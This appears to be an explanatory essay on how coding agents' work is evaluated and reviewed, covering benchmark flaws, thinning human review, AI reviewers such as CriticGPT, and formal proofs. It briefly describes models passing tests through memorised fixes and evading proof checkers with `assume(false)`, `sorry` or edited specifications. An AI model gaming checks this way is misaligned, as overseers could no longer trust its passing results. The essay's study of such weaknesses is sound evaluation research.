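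In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the official repair created but the description doesn't mention. A patch that uses any other name fails before the tests start.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for something the description had left out. For example, one Sympy pull request fixed three bugs in a function called `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had various flaws.

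A model can pass such tests if it has memorized the official fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the name from Django's later release history. Partly for this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

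OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. A separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

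That 30% includes tasks with tests that check too little, so it isn't a rate of false rejection. The engineers chose such weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did for 4.1%. The other problems were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. Only the flagged tasks were reviewed closely, so the audit could have missed flaws in the others.

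### Do METR and OpenAI disagree?

METR found far fewer false rejections than OpenAI. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, covering 27 bugs, and would have merged a patch for only one of those bugs.

| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **What reviewers examined** | Failed patches for 27 bugs, not chosen at random | 138 tasks that o3 often failed |
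| **What counted as an error** | A failed patch that a maintainer would merge | A flaw that made the task extremely difficult or impossible |
| **Result** | 1 of 27 bugs (3.7%) | 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%) |

Tasks with impossible tests are bound to be common among those that a model keeps failing, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%. METR's one case in 27 is compatible with that, because even if the sample were random, it would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

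The two organisations also counted different things, because METR counted false rejections and the other counted flawed tests. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` is flawed whatever patches the agents write, but it causes a false rejection only when somebody submits a correct patch with another name. METR also applied a higher standard, and didn't count a rejection as false if the patch fixed the bug but was too untidy to merge.

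These differences explain most of the contrast, but not every published estimate. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, while OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16.4% are. Either OpenAI's reviewers applied a stricter definition of a flaw or Epoch's estimate was too low.

False rejections would narrow METR's 24-point gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Correcting for the one case in 27 made little difference. The assumption doesn't affect the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

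### Qualities that more tests could cover

Some of what a reviewer looks for could be tested, but nobody has written the tests. This includes behaviour on other inputs, like the numeric password, and effects on other parts of the project. Security can also be partly tested, for example by sending a program a known type of malicious input and confirming that it does no harm. Yu and colleagues warn that patches accepted by weak tests may lack input checks and so create vulnerabilities, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

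Agents' pull requests often lack a useful measurement of speed, even though speed is easy to measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied fixes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. In most of the merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show that the fix worked. About a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used unrealistically small workloads. The study found no association between including a test and getting the fix merged.

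FrontierCode rules out such tests by requiring the agent's tests to fail on the original code, as a reproduction test must. For a speed fix, the agent would have to write a test with a time limit that the old code exceeds.

### Qualities with rough measures

Other qualities have no exact test, but a program can estimate them. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that a passing patch can introduce, including needless complexity, duplicated logic and poor error handling. A tool can count repeated lines or branches, and a style checker can enforce a project's formatting rules. Such counts are useful as warnings, but two similar passages may be easier to read than one complicated function that replaces both.

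One way to estimate whether a patch is too large is to compare it with the developers' own repair. *Learning to Commit* (2026) uses

line deviation = (lines in the agent's patch − lines in the developers' patch) / lines in the developers' patch

If the developers changed 20 lines and the agent changed 50, the deviation is 1.5. The study also divides the number of files that both patches changed by the number that either changed. These measures require an existing repair for comparison, and they penalise legitimate alternatives to it. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed in form from the developers' version, some because they changed a different part of the program.

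Another method is to remove pieces of a patch and see whether the rest still works. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) applies this method to 6,724 passing patches from SWE-bench Verified. Its cleanup procedure always leaves at least one piece of changed code, so it can't shorten the 3,781 patches that had only one. One version uses the agent's own tests to check what remains. The researchers ran those tests on 2,945 patches, and for 450 of them the tests didn't pass reliably even before any code was removed. The method also depends on how thorough the tests are, because it may remove an edit that handles an input no test covers.

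A language model can estimate qualities that are harder to count, such as readability or whether new code follows the conventions of the surrounding code. FrontierCode combines these estimates with fixed limits on which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add.

### Qualities that depend on judgement

A reviewer also has to decide whether a change belongs in the project and whether other people will be able to maintain it. One FrontierCode task requires a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that all of a program's warnings should go through. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the others directly to standard error. Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, these warnings would be split between the file and standard error.

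The maintainer made this a blocker, so the benchmark can check for it automatically. But someone who knew the project had to foresee the problem and decide it was serious enough to prevent a merge. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch and tidied it up later.

Experienced developers often disagree even about whether a patch is correct. In an earlier study described by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them. Together with METR's 68% baseline, this suggests that no test suite could predict every reviewer's decision, because another reviewer, or the same one on another day, might decide differently.

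Building on code can partly measure its maintainability. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has an agent make a second change on top of a first one written by either a person or an agent, and compares how often the final code solves the problem in each case. This replaces an opinion about the first change with a test result. However, the result reflects how well the code suited one particular follow-up by an agent rather than a person, and a reviewer usually has to decide before anyone knows what the next change will be.

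## What happens to human review when code arrives faster than people can read it?

At one company that researchers followed for 28 months, the number of pull requests tripled and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The company's measures of quality after merging hardly changed, but those measures partly depend on people noticing faults. In public projects, people now review more of AI agents' pull requests than in 2025, but they write fewer comments per line of code.

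### What review is for

In a code review, someone other than the author reads a change, then approves it or asks for revisions. Besides finding defects, review teaches at least one more person how the new code works and makes somebody responsible for the decision to merge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists training newcomers and keeping a team aware of each other's work among the purposes of review. Automated tests can take over some of the search for defects, but passing them doesn't teach anyone the code or make anyone responsible for it.

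Studies from before coding agents reached different conclusions about how well review finds defects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues of the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK for the finding that more participation in reviews predicts fewer defects after release. This is a correlation, and teams that review more may also be more careful in other ways. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford were sceptical of review in a 2015 paper titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*.

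The size of a change matters because reviewers have limited attention. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a change's size, how spread out its edits were and how a tool presented it all affected the reviewer's load and how well defects were detected. A reviewer with half an hour has 18 seconds per line for a 100-line change, but only 1.8 seconds per line for a 1,000-line change.

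The teaching purpose of review also becomes more important when agents write the code. A human author normally understands the code before review begins, but with an agent's code the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, if anyone does. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers with a weaker grasp of the concepts and made them worse at reading and debugging code.

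### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company with several hundred engineers that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without capping their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

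The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from general trends, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the original level by April 2026. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

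The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the company didn't reach the target by splitting work into smaller pieces. By the end, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company handled the extra load mainly with automated review. AI reviewers examined about 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

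Human reviews also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while about half continued to receive a silent approval, meaning an approval without a comment. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the absolute numbers, scaled to 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
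|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and silently approved about twice as many as before. A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully or skimmed it, since a careful reader may have nothing to add.

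After the target was announced, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

The company's overall delays later fell because a growing share of pull requests merged without a written human comment, which was faster. He and colleagues measured the time from a change's first commit (a saved set of edits) to merging, and tracked the time that the slowest 10% of pull requests exceeded. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. For those with a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

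### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They warn that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because with lenient or automated review "the gate itself has changed". For example, a team that approved every pull request would have a perfect merge rate regardless of the quality of its code.

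They therefore also looked at what happened after merging. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier pull requests, declined slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written pull requests were more likely than others to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week. But they were also more likely, by almost the same margin, to open a pull request for a new feature, so they may just have been busier. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out other harms.

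The revert rate is hard to interpret because it combines two quantities:

share reverted = share faulty × share of faulty changes that somebody finds and reverts

If 4% of changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. The rate is still 2% if 8% of changes are faulty and developers find and revert only a quarter of them. The share they find could easily fall when fewer people read the code.

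Developers can also fix a fault with a new patch instead of undoing the old one. At this company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The data don't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. *Who Finishes the Job?*, a study of public projects, found that merged pull requests from agents had higher odds of needing a later fix than those written by humans.

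Some faults also take a long time to appear, like the memory leak in Bun that became serious only after thousands of builds. Others, such as duplicated logic or a design that the next engineer can't follow, never cause a revert. Changes merged near the end of the study had little time to cause visible problems.

This is one company with generous budgets and many new repositories, where the gains from AI were largest. He and colleagues regard their estimates of the productivity gain as an upper limit rather than an industry average. A company that adopted AI more slowly might put less strain on its reviewers.

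### From code written to software released

If human steps such as review hold back delivery, the gains from AI should shrink between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern in records of which AI tools more than 100,000 GitHub developers used. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The corresponding increases were only 50% for the number of projects and 30% for releases.

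The contrast between 180% and 30% may be somewhat overstated. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly. If so, it is fairer to compare the 30% figure for releases with the 140% increase from the other two types of tool, which is still far larger.

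Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A standard formula for output with an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = (½ × AI<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

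Both inputs start at 1, with equal weights assumed here for illustration. If the AI input rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI input would raise output by no more than 26%.

Human review is one of several steps that could be the bottleneck, because developers also have to test, polish and release their software, and work out what people want. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Faster review would not increase usage if people don't want the new apps.

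In a preliminary paper, the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed Jellyfish data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, says they found that AI made coding faster but did not significantly increase the number of features shipped.

Jellyfish also reports that pull requests are moving through its customers' pipelines faster, whereas He and colleagues found slower reviews. Both findings can be true. Jellyfish suggests that many companies use AI mainly for low-risk work, which should be quick to review. Pull requests that bypass human review also move quickly, so shorter delays don't show that reviewers are keeping up.

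### Are public projects reviewing more or less?

Two studies of public GitHub projects seem to reach opposite conclusions. Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per line of code had fallen sharply by June 2026, while Agarwal and colleagues found that far fewer pull requests from AI agents were going unreviewed by February 2026.

| | Bodkin and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
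| **Projects** | 2,135 repositories from AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects | 2,860 repositories of many kinds, each with both agent and human pull requests |
| **Measure** | Human comments per thousand changed lines, in merged pull requests that a person reviewed | Share of merged pull requests that no person reviewed |
| **Period** | Early 2024 to mid-2026 | Mid-2025 to February 2026 |
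| **AI pull requests** | Fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate | Fell from over 50% to about 12% |
| **Other pull requests** | Fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate | Steady at about 14% |

Much of the conflict disappears because the first measure counts how much reviewers write, while the second counts whether anyone reviews at all. If a project starts requiring one approval for every agent pull request, fewer will go unreviewed, but comments per line will fall if most of those approvals come without comments. Bodkin and colleagues saw something similar in pull requests with no detected AI use. People still reviewed about 80% of them, while comments per line halved.

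The starting points also differ. Bodkin and colleagues compare recent reviews with those of early 2024, before coding agents were common. Agarwal and colleagues start from mid-2025, when agents were new and many projects merged the agents' work unchecked. The later fall to 12% is a recovery from that unusual period and brings agents roughly level with people.

Comments per line can also fall without reviewers becoming less careful. If a model takes 200 lines to do what a person would do in 100, and a reviewer writes two comments either way, the rate halves. The median regular contributor in Bodkin and colleagues' sample submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. Reviewers are still giving each line less attention, but they may be giving each change at least as much as before.

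The group without detected AI use probably includes some AI-written code, which could explain part of the fall in that group. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, and treat this as a minimum.

Review was rarest for the most prolific accounts. Bodkin and colleagues set aside 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, whether or not they showed signs of AI use. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests in the recent period, compared with about 50% in early 2024. Among fleet operators in repositories that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%.

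### Who counts as a reviewer?

Suppose a developer has an agent write a patch, then reads it and merges it. The developer is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but if the agent is only a tool, the developer is checking their own work and nobody else has looked at it.

One of Agarwal and colleagues' results reverses depending on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. In the average project, that person was the only human reviewer of 40.1% of agent pull requests, and someone else helped review another 25.4%. If the person who invoked the agent counts, 65.5% of agent pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If not, the figure for agents is 25.4%. These averages weight every project equally and cover the whole period, including the early months when many agent pull requests had no review.

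The same issue may help explain a result in *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026). Of the merged pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent and submitted themselves, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of merged pull requests with no agent involved. But of the closed pull requests that agents submitted from their own accounts, merged or not, only 1.3% had no human feedback. The developer who requested the work counts as someone else when the agent submits it, but as the author when they submit it themselves.

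Gao and colleagues also found that AI-assisted pull requests got the least scrutiny when they came from people who had written none of the project's existing code, though reviewers might be expected to check those most closely. About 87% of these contributors' merged AI-assisted pull requests received no outside feedback, compared with 23% for similar contributors working without an agent. The researchers suspect that many of the AI-assisted changes were easy, but they didn't test this.

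Individual reviewers may be getting less careful even as projects review more. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by another group, *Habituation at the gate*, which found that reviewers approved more agent code and commented less over time.

### How a passing test report affects attention

A reviewer often sees that an agent's patch has passed its tests before reading any of the code. Most of the evidence about how this affects the review is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which people judged code by how readable or plausible it looked, or by whether its tests passed, rather than by its correctness.

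To understand why review changes, Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions. They used a language model to sort the claims, then built a theory from them by hand. One claim is that polished code makes reviewers less wary, so they read less closely and miss more. Another is that a heavy workload has the same effect. A third is that shallow reading leaves reviewers with a poorer understanding of the project, which makes their next review worse. These claims are developers' published opinions, not measurements, and the researchers present their theory as a set of hypotheses to test.

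Reviewers can still scrutinize code that has passed its tests. The maintainers in METR's study knew that every patch had passed automated tests but rejected about half anyway. The study had no comparison group of reviewers who didn't know the test results, so it can't show whether knowing them made the maintainers more lenient.

A reviewer can reasonably be somewhat less suspicious of a patch that passes, since passing makes it more likely to be correct. But in the earlier example of the precision ceiling, an accepted patch had an 80% chance of being correct for the easier bug and only 33% for the harder one. The reviewer sees the same report in both cases, though it deserves less trust for the harder bug.

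The test report can also help the reviewer decide where to look. If a patch passes, any remaining faults are ones the tests missed, so repeating the tested cases by hand is mostly a waste of time. A reviewer can find more by checking which inputs the tests left out and where the expected answers came from.

Being accountable may also keep reviewers alert. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. This suggests that making one named person answer for a change could lead to closer reading than just requiring that somebody approve it.

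### Matching the depth of review to the risk

A team that can't read everything carefully has to choose what to read. Suppose it has 20 hours a week to review 100 pull requests, and a careful review takes half an hour. Dividing the time equally gives each pull request only 12 minutes. If 20 of them affect passwords, payments or stored data, the team could spend 10 hours reviewing those carefully. The other 10 hours would cover 20 of the remaining 80, leaving 60 to automated checks.

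Developers disagree about whether formal review rules slow work down. Agarwal and colleagues propose that requiring human approval only for important changes would shorten delays, while requiring it for every change would lengthen them. They did not test this, and shorter delays would not show that people were reviewing the right changes.

Some projects already seem to decide what to review based on the type of change. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes to a program's structure that should preserve its behaviour) and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes ranged only from 8% to 14%.

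People should review changes to tests, even though users never run them, because tests determine which later patches a person will see. If an agent adds a test that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year and nobody reads it, the test will reject every correct version of `isLeapYear` from then on. A risk-based review rule should therefore treat changes to the tests as changes to the filter that later patches must pass.

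The size of a change is also a poor guide to its risk. In the Bun port, the fault that stopped pages from refreshing came from a single assertion that looked the same in both languages. A rule based on which parts of the system a change affects is likely to work better than one based on the change's length or the agent's description of it.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can go through without human review, setting targets for how many people review and how thoroughly, and tracking which code people no longer read. Tracking matters because a team that never looks at the changes it classifies as low-risk can't find out whether it has misclassified any.

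Random checks are one way to find out whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors at AI companies pick a piece of work at random and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on that work would have to wait.

The audits test whether people understand the code, not whether it is correct. If the failure rate is 25%, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if the rate is 5%, the same chance requires 90. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest also auditing work that shows signs of weak review. They have not yet tried the audits at a company.

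## Can a second model or a formal proof do the reviewer's work?

A second model can take over part of the search for bugs, but it raises false alarms. Recent studies of deployed AI reviewers measure merging and comments rather than missed bugs. A formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee because it shows that the code meets a written specification for every input, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes what people want.

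### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer is a language model that comments on a pull request before a person reviews it, or instead of a person. The scaffold gives the model the changed lines and the author's description, usually with some of the surrounding code. Some AI reviewers are agents that can also search the rest of the project and run its tests. The scaffold then posts the model's comments on the pull request, most of them about particular lines. If a patch added the careless `isLeapYear`, a useful comment would be that the function returns true for 1900.

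A model that helps a scaffold choose between candidates can simply return a score, but a reviewer's comment has to name a fault. This makes the comment easier to check, in this case by running the function on 1900. It also means a developer has to spend time investigating and dismissing every wrong comment.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained an early model of this kind, CriticGPT, to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training in three steps:

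1. Contractors take code that ChatGPT has written, add subtle bugs and describe each bug as a reviewer would.
2. Models write several critiques of the altered code, and the contractors rank them. The contractors know where the bug is, so they can tell which critiques found it.
3. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that this model rates highly.

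One task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass the check.

CriticGPT caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed code without its help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained mostly on inserted bugs, but ChatGPT, which lacked that training, also beat the contractors. On code where a model had made the errors itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

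The programs were short, and CriticGPT couldn't look through a project's other files. The contractors weren't maintainers who knew the code, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models. The result shows that a model can beat a paid reviewer at finding bugs in unfamiliar snippets, which is easier than reviewing a change to a large project.

### More bugs found or fewer false alarms

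CriticGPT also reported more trivial or imaginary problems than the contractors did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 versions of each critique and keeping the one with the highest value of

rating + weight × number of passages criticised

where the rating comes from the model that predicts contractors' rankings. A larger weight favours longer critiques, which find more bugs and raise more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques raised fewer false alarms than the model alone and found more problems than contractors working alone.

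To see why the choice of weight matters, suppose 100 pull requests contain 20 serious bugs. At a strict setting, the reviewing model posts 15 comments, 12 of which identify a real bug. At a lenient setting, it posts 80 comments, 16 of which do.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Bugs found, out of 20** | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| **False alarms** | 3 | 64 |
| **Share of comments that are right (precision)** | 80% | 20% |

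The lenient setting finds four more bugs but raises 61 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, finding the extra bugs takes about five more hours of work. That is a small amount of time for software that handles payments but a large amount for an internal tool. Developers who find that four comments in five are wrong may also stop reading them, which the table doesn't account for.

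### How deployed reviewers perform

Developers seem to ignore most comments from AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. The share addressed is only a rough guide to precision, since a busy developer may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one.

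In their own study of coding agents' public pull requests, they compared those that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. When only AI reviewers had commented, 45.2% of 281 pull requests were eventually merged, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 when only people had. This doesn't show that the AI reviews caused the lower merge rate. People may not bother to comment on a pull request they have no interest in merging, which would leave only the AI reviewer's comments.

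Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for useful comments on the 98 pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on and that the projects closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it contained keywords for serious problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. On 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful by this measure. For GitHub's Copilot reviewer, the average share was about 20%. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. The keywords can also miss good comments, such as "This returns true for 1900", which points out a bug without mentioning a crash or a security hole.

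Neither result shows how many bugs the AI reviewers missed. To count them, researchers would need code with known bugs, as in the CriticGPT experiment, but in pull requests from real projects with many files.

### Merge times with GitHub's Copilot reviewer

GitHub released a public preview of its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. The reviewer comments on specific lines, summarises the change and suggests revisions, but a human maintainer still decides whether to merge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studies its effects in 3,937 public Python projects by comparing 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who didn't, over the two years to February 2026.

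At any given moment, an open pull request written by a person and reviewed by Copilot was an estimated 1.04 times as likely to be merged as one that Copilot had not reviewed. For pull requests from bot accounts, this figure, called a hazard ratio, was 0.79. If merging happened at a constant rate and half of the unreviewed pull requests merged within 24 hours, half of the reviewed ones would merge within about 23 hours if people wrote them and 31 hours if they came from bots.

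The figure for bots is hard to interpret. The comparison group contains every pull request that Copilot did not review, and people wrote most of those. Bots' pull requests may take longer to merge, whoever reviews them. Most of the bots are also older programs that follow fixed rules, for example to make routine updates, rather than coding agents. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts used a language model.

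The human figure is more reliable, but it isn't evidence that Copilot catches bugs. A reviewer that approved everything without comment would speed up merging, while one that found a serious fault would delay it until the author fixed the fault. Maintainers also decide when to request a Copilot review, and may do so for simple changes. When Xu and colleagues took size into account, the ratio for a change of average size rose to 1.16, and the advantage shrank by about 2% with each doubling of the lines added.

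After maintainers started using Copilot, they handled about 10% more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14% more review comments. Contributions from people rose sharply in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group, while contributions from bots kept growing.

### Does AI review help people keep up?

Developers mostly believe that AI review helps them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August 2026. About 82% had used AI to review code. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had reduced it, while 68% reported an improvement in speed and 11% a decline.

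Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't. This probably doesn't mean that AI review causes the difficulty, because the interviews suggest that developers turn to it when they have too much to review. Newman and colleagues also had few people to compare against, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. The survey therefore can't rule out that AI review helps.

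One reason may be that AI comments create work. When respondents see AI comments on a pull request, 89% check whether they are valid. Another is that AI increases the volume and size of changes. Since AI began writing code, 56% of developers said keeping up had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors use an AI reviewer and deal with its comments before asking a colleague to look. The author then has to dismiss the false alarms, but only once and before anyone else has spent time on the change.

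The division of labour between reviewers and AI is already shifting. In all, 71% of respondents said they now focus more on matters such as design and the purpose of a change. Some of the interviewees trusted AI to clear up the smaller faults first, but subtle errors still get through. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved one problem but caused another when people viewed their mail in the usual way. The team noticed only after merging the fix. Review also felt less like an opportunity for mentoring to 62% of respondents.

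### Would a different model notice different bugs?

If the model that wrote the code misunderstood the task, another copy of it may make the same mistake and approve the code. Chowdhury and colleagues raise the concern that AI reviewers often check code written by a model from the same company, but they don't test it.

A reviewer from the same model family as the author can find some faults. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model it criticised started from the same trained model, and in the Bun port, copies of Claude caught serious memory errors in code that other copies had written. In both cases, the reviewer had a different job from the author. CriticGPT had special training, and the Bun reviewers assumed from the start that the code was wrong.

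A reviewer from a different model family may help further, but probably by less than it would if its errors were fully independent. In Kohli's experiment, where models judged pairs of sentences, nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. That result may not carry over to code. A direct test would give the same faulty patches to reviewers from the family of the model that wrote them and to reviewers from other families, allow every reviewer the same number of false alarms, and count the faults that only the reviewers from other families found. A team can run a small version on bugs it has already fixed, using the pull requests that introduced them.

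### How a program checks a proof

A formal proof covers the inputs that an AI reviewer or a test suite might overlook. Its specification usually consists of preconditions, which define what inputs the function must accept, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the output. A tool combines the specification and the code into a mathematical claim that for every input that meets the preconditions, the output meets the postconditions.

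Two types of tool check such claims. Verifying compilers, such as Dafny and Verus, try to prove the claim automatically, and the programmer adds hints when the automatic proof fails. Dafny is its own language, while Verus checks Rust code. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and a core program called the kernel checks every step.

Loops need the most help, because a loop may run any number of times. The usual hint is an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly takes the last digit of what remains and adds it to the end of the result. For 123, the two numbers go through these stages:

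| What remains | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The invariant is that moving all the remaining digits across would give the right answer. It is true at the start, and it stays true each time a digit is moved. When no digits remain, the result must be the right answer. The argument works for any number of digits, so no one has to test every case.

With a sound checker, a program that violates its specification has almost no chance of passing. The precision ceiling, measured against the specification, is therefore close to 100%, and the scaffold can make as many attempts as its budget allows. Letting the model revise its program until it passes is also much safer with a sound checker than with tests, because revisions made to pass tests may work only on the inputs tested.

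A program that passes a formal check can still be wrong, because the checker may have a bug or the tool may translate the code into logic incorrectly. To test their translation, Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs matched those of the originals every time. A model can also try to get around the check. In Verus, the line `assume(false)` makes the checker accept a falsehood, from which anything follows, and in Lean the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Checkers can reject both. A scaffold also has to stop the model from editing the specification, since any output satisfies a postcondition of `true`.

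### A sorting function that returns nothing

Even when nobody tampers with it, a specification can permit programs that nobody wants. Here is a function in Dafny that should sort a list of whole numbers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It requires the output `b` to be in order, meaning that no item is larger than one that comes after it. The function body ignores the input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items that could be out of order, so the proof succeeds.

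The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. "Every item in one list is also in the other" isn't enough, because a function could then turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and lose a duplicate. Each item has to appear the same number of times in both lists, which Dafny expresses by comparing multisets, collections that count repeats:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
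```

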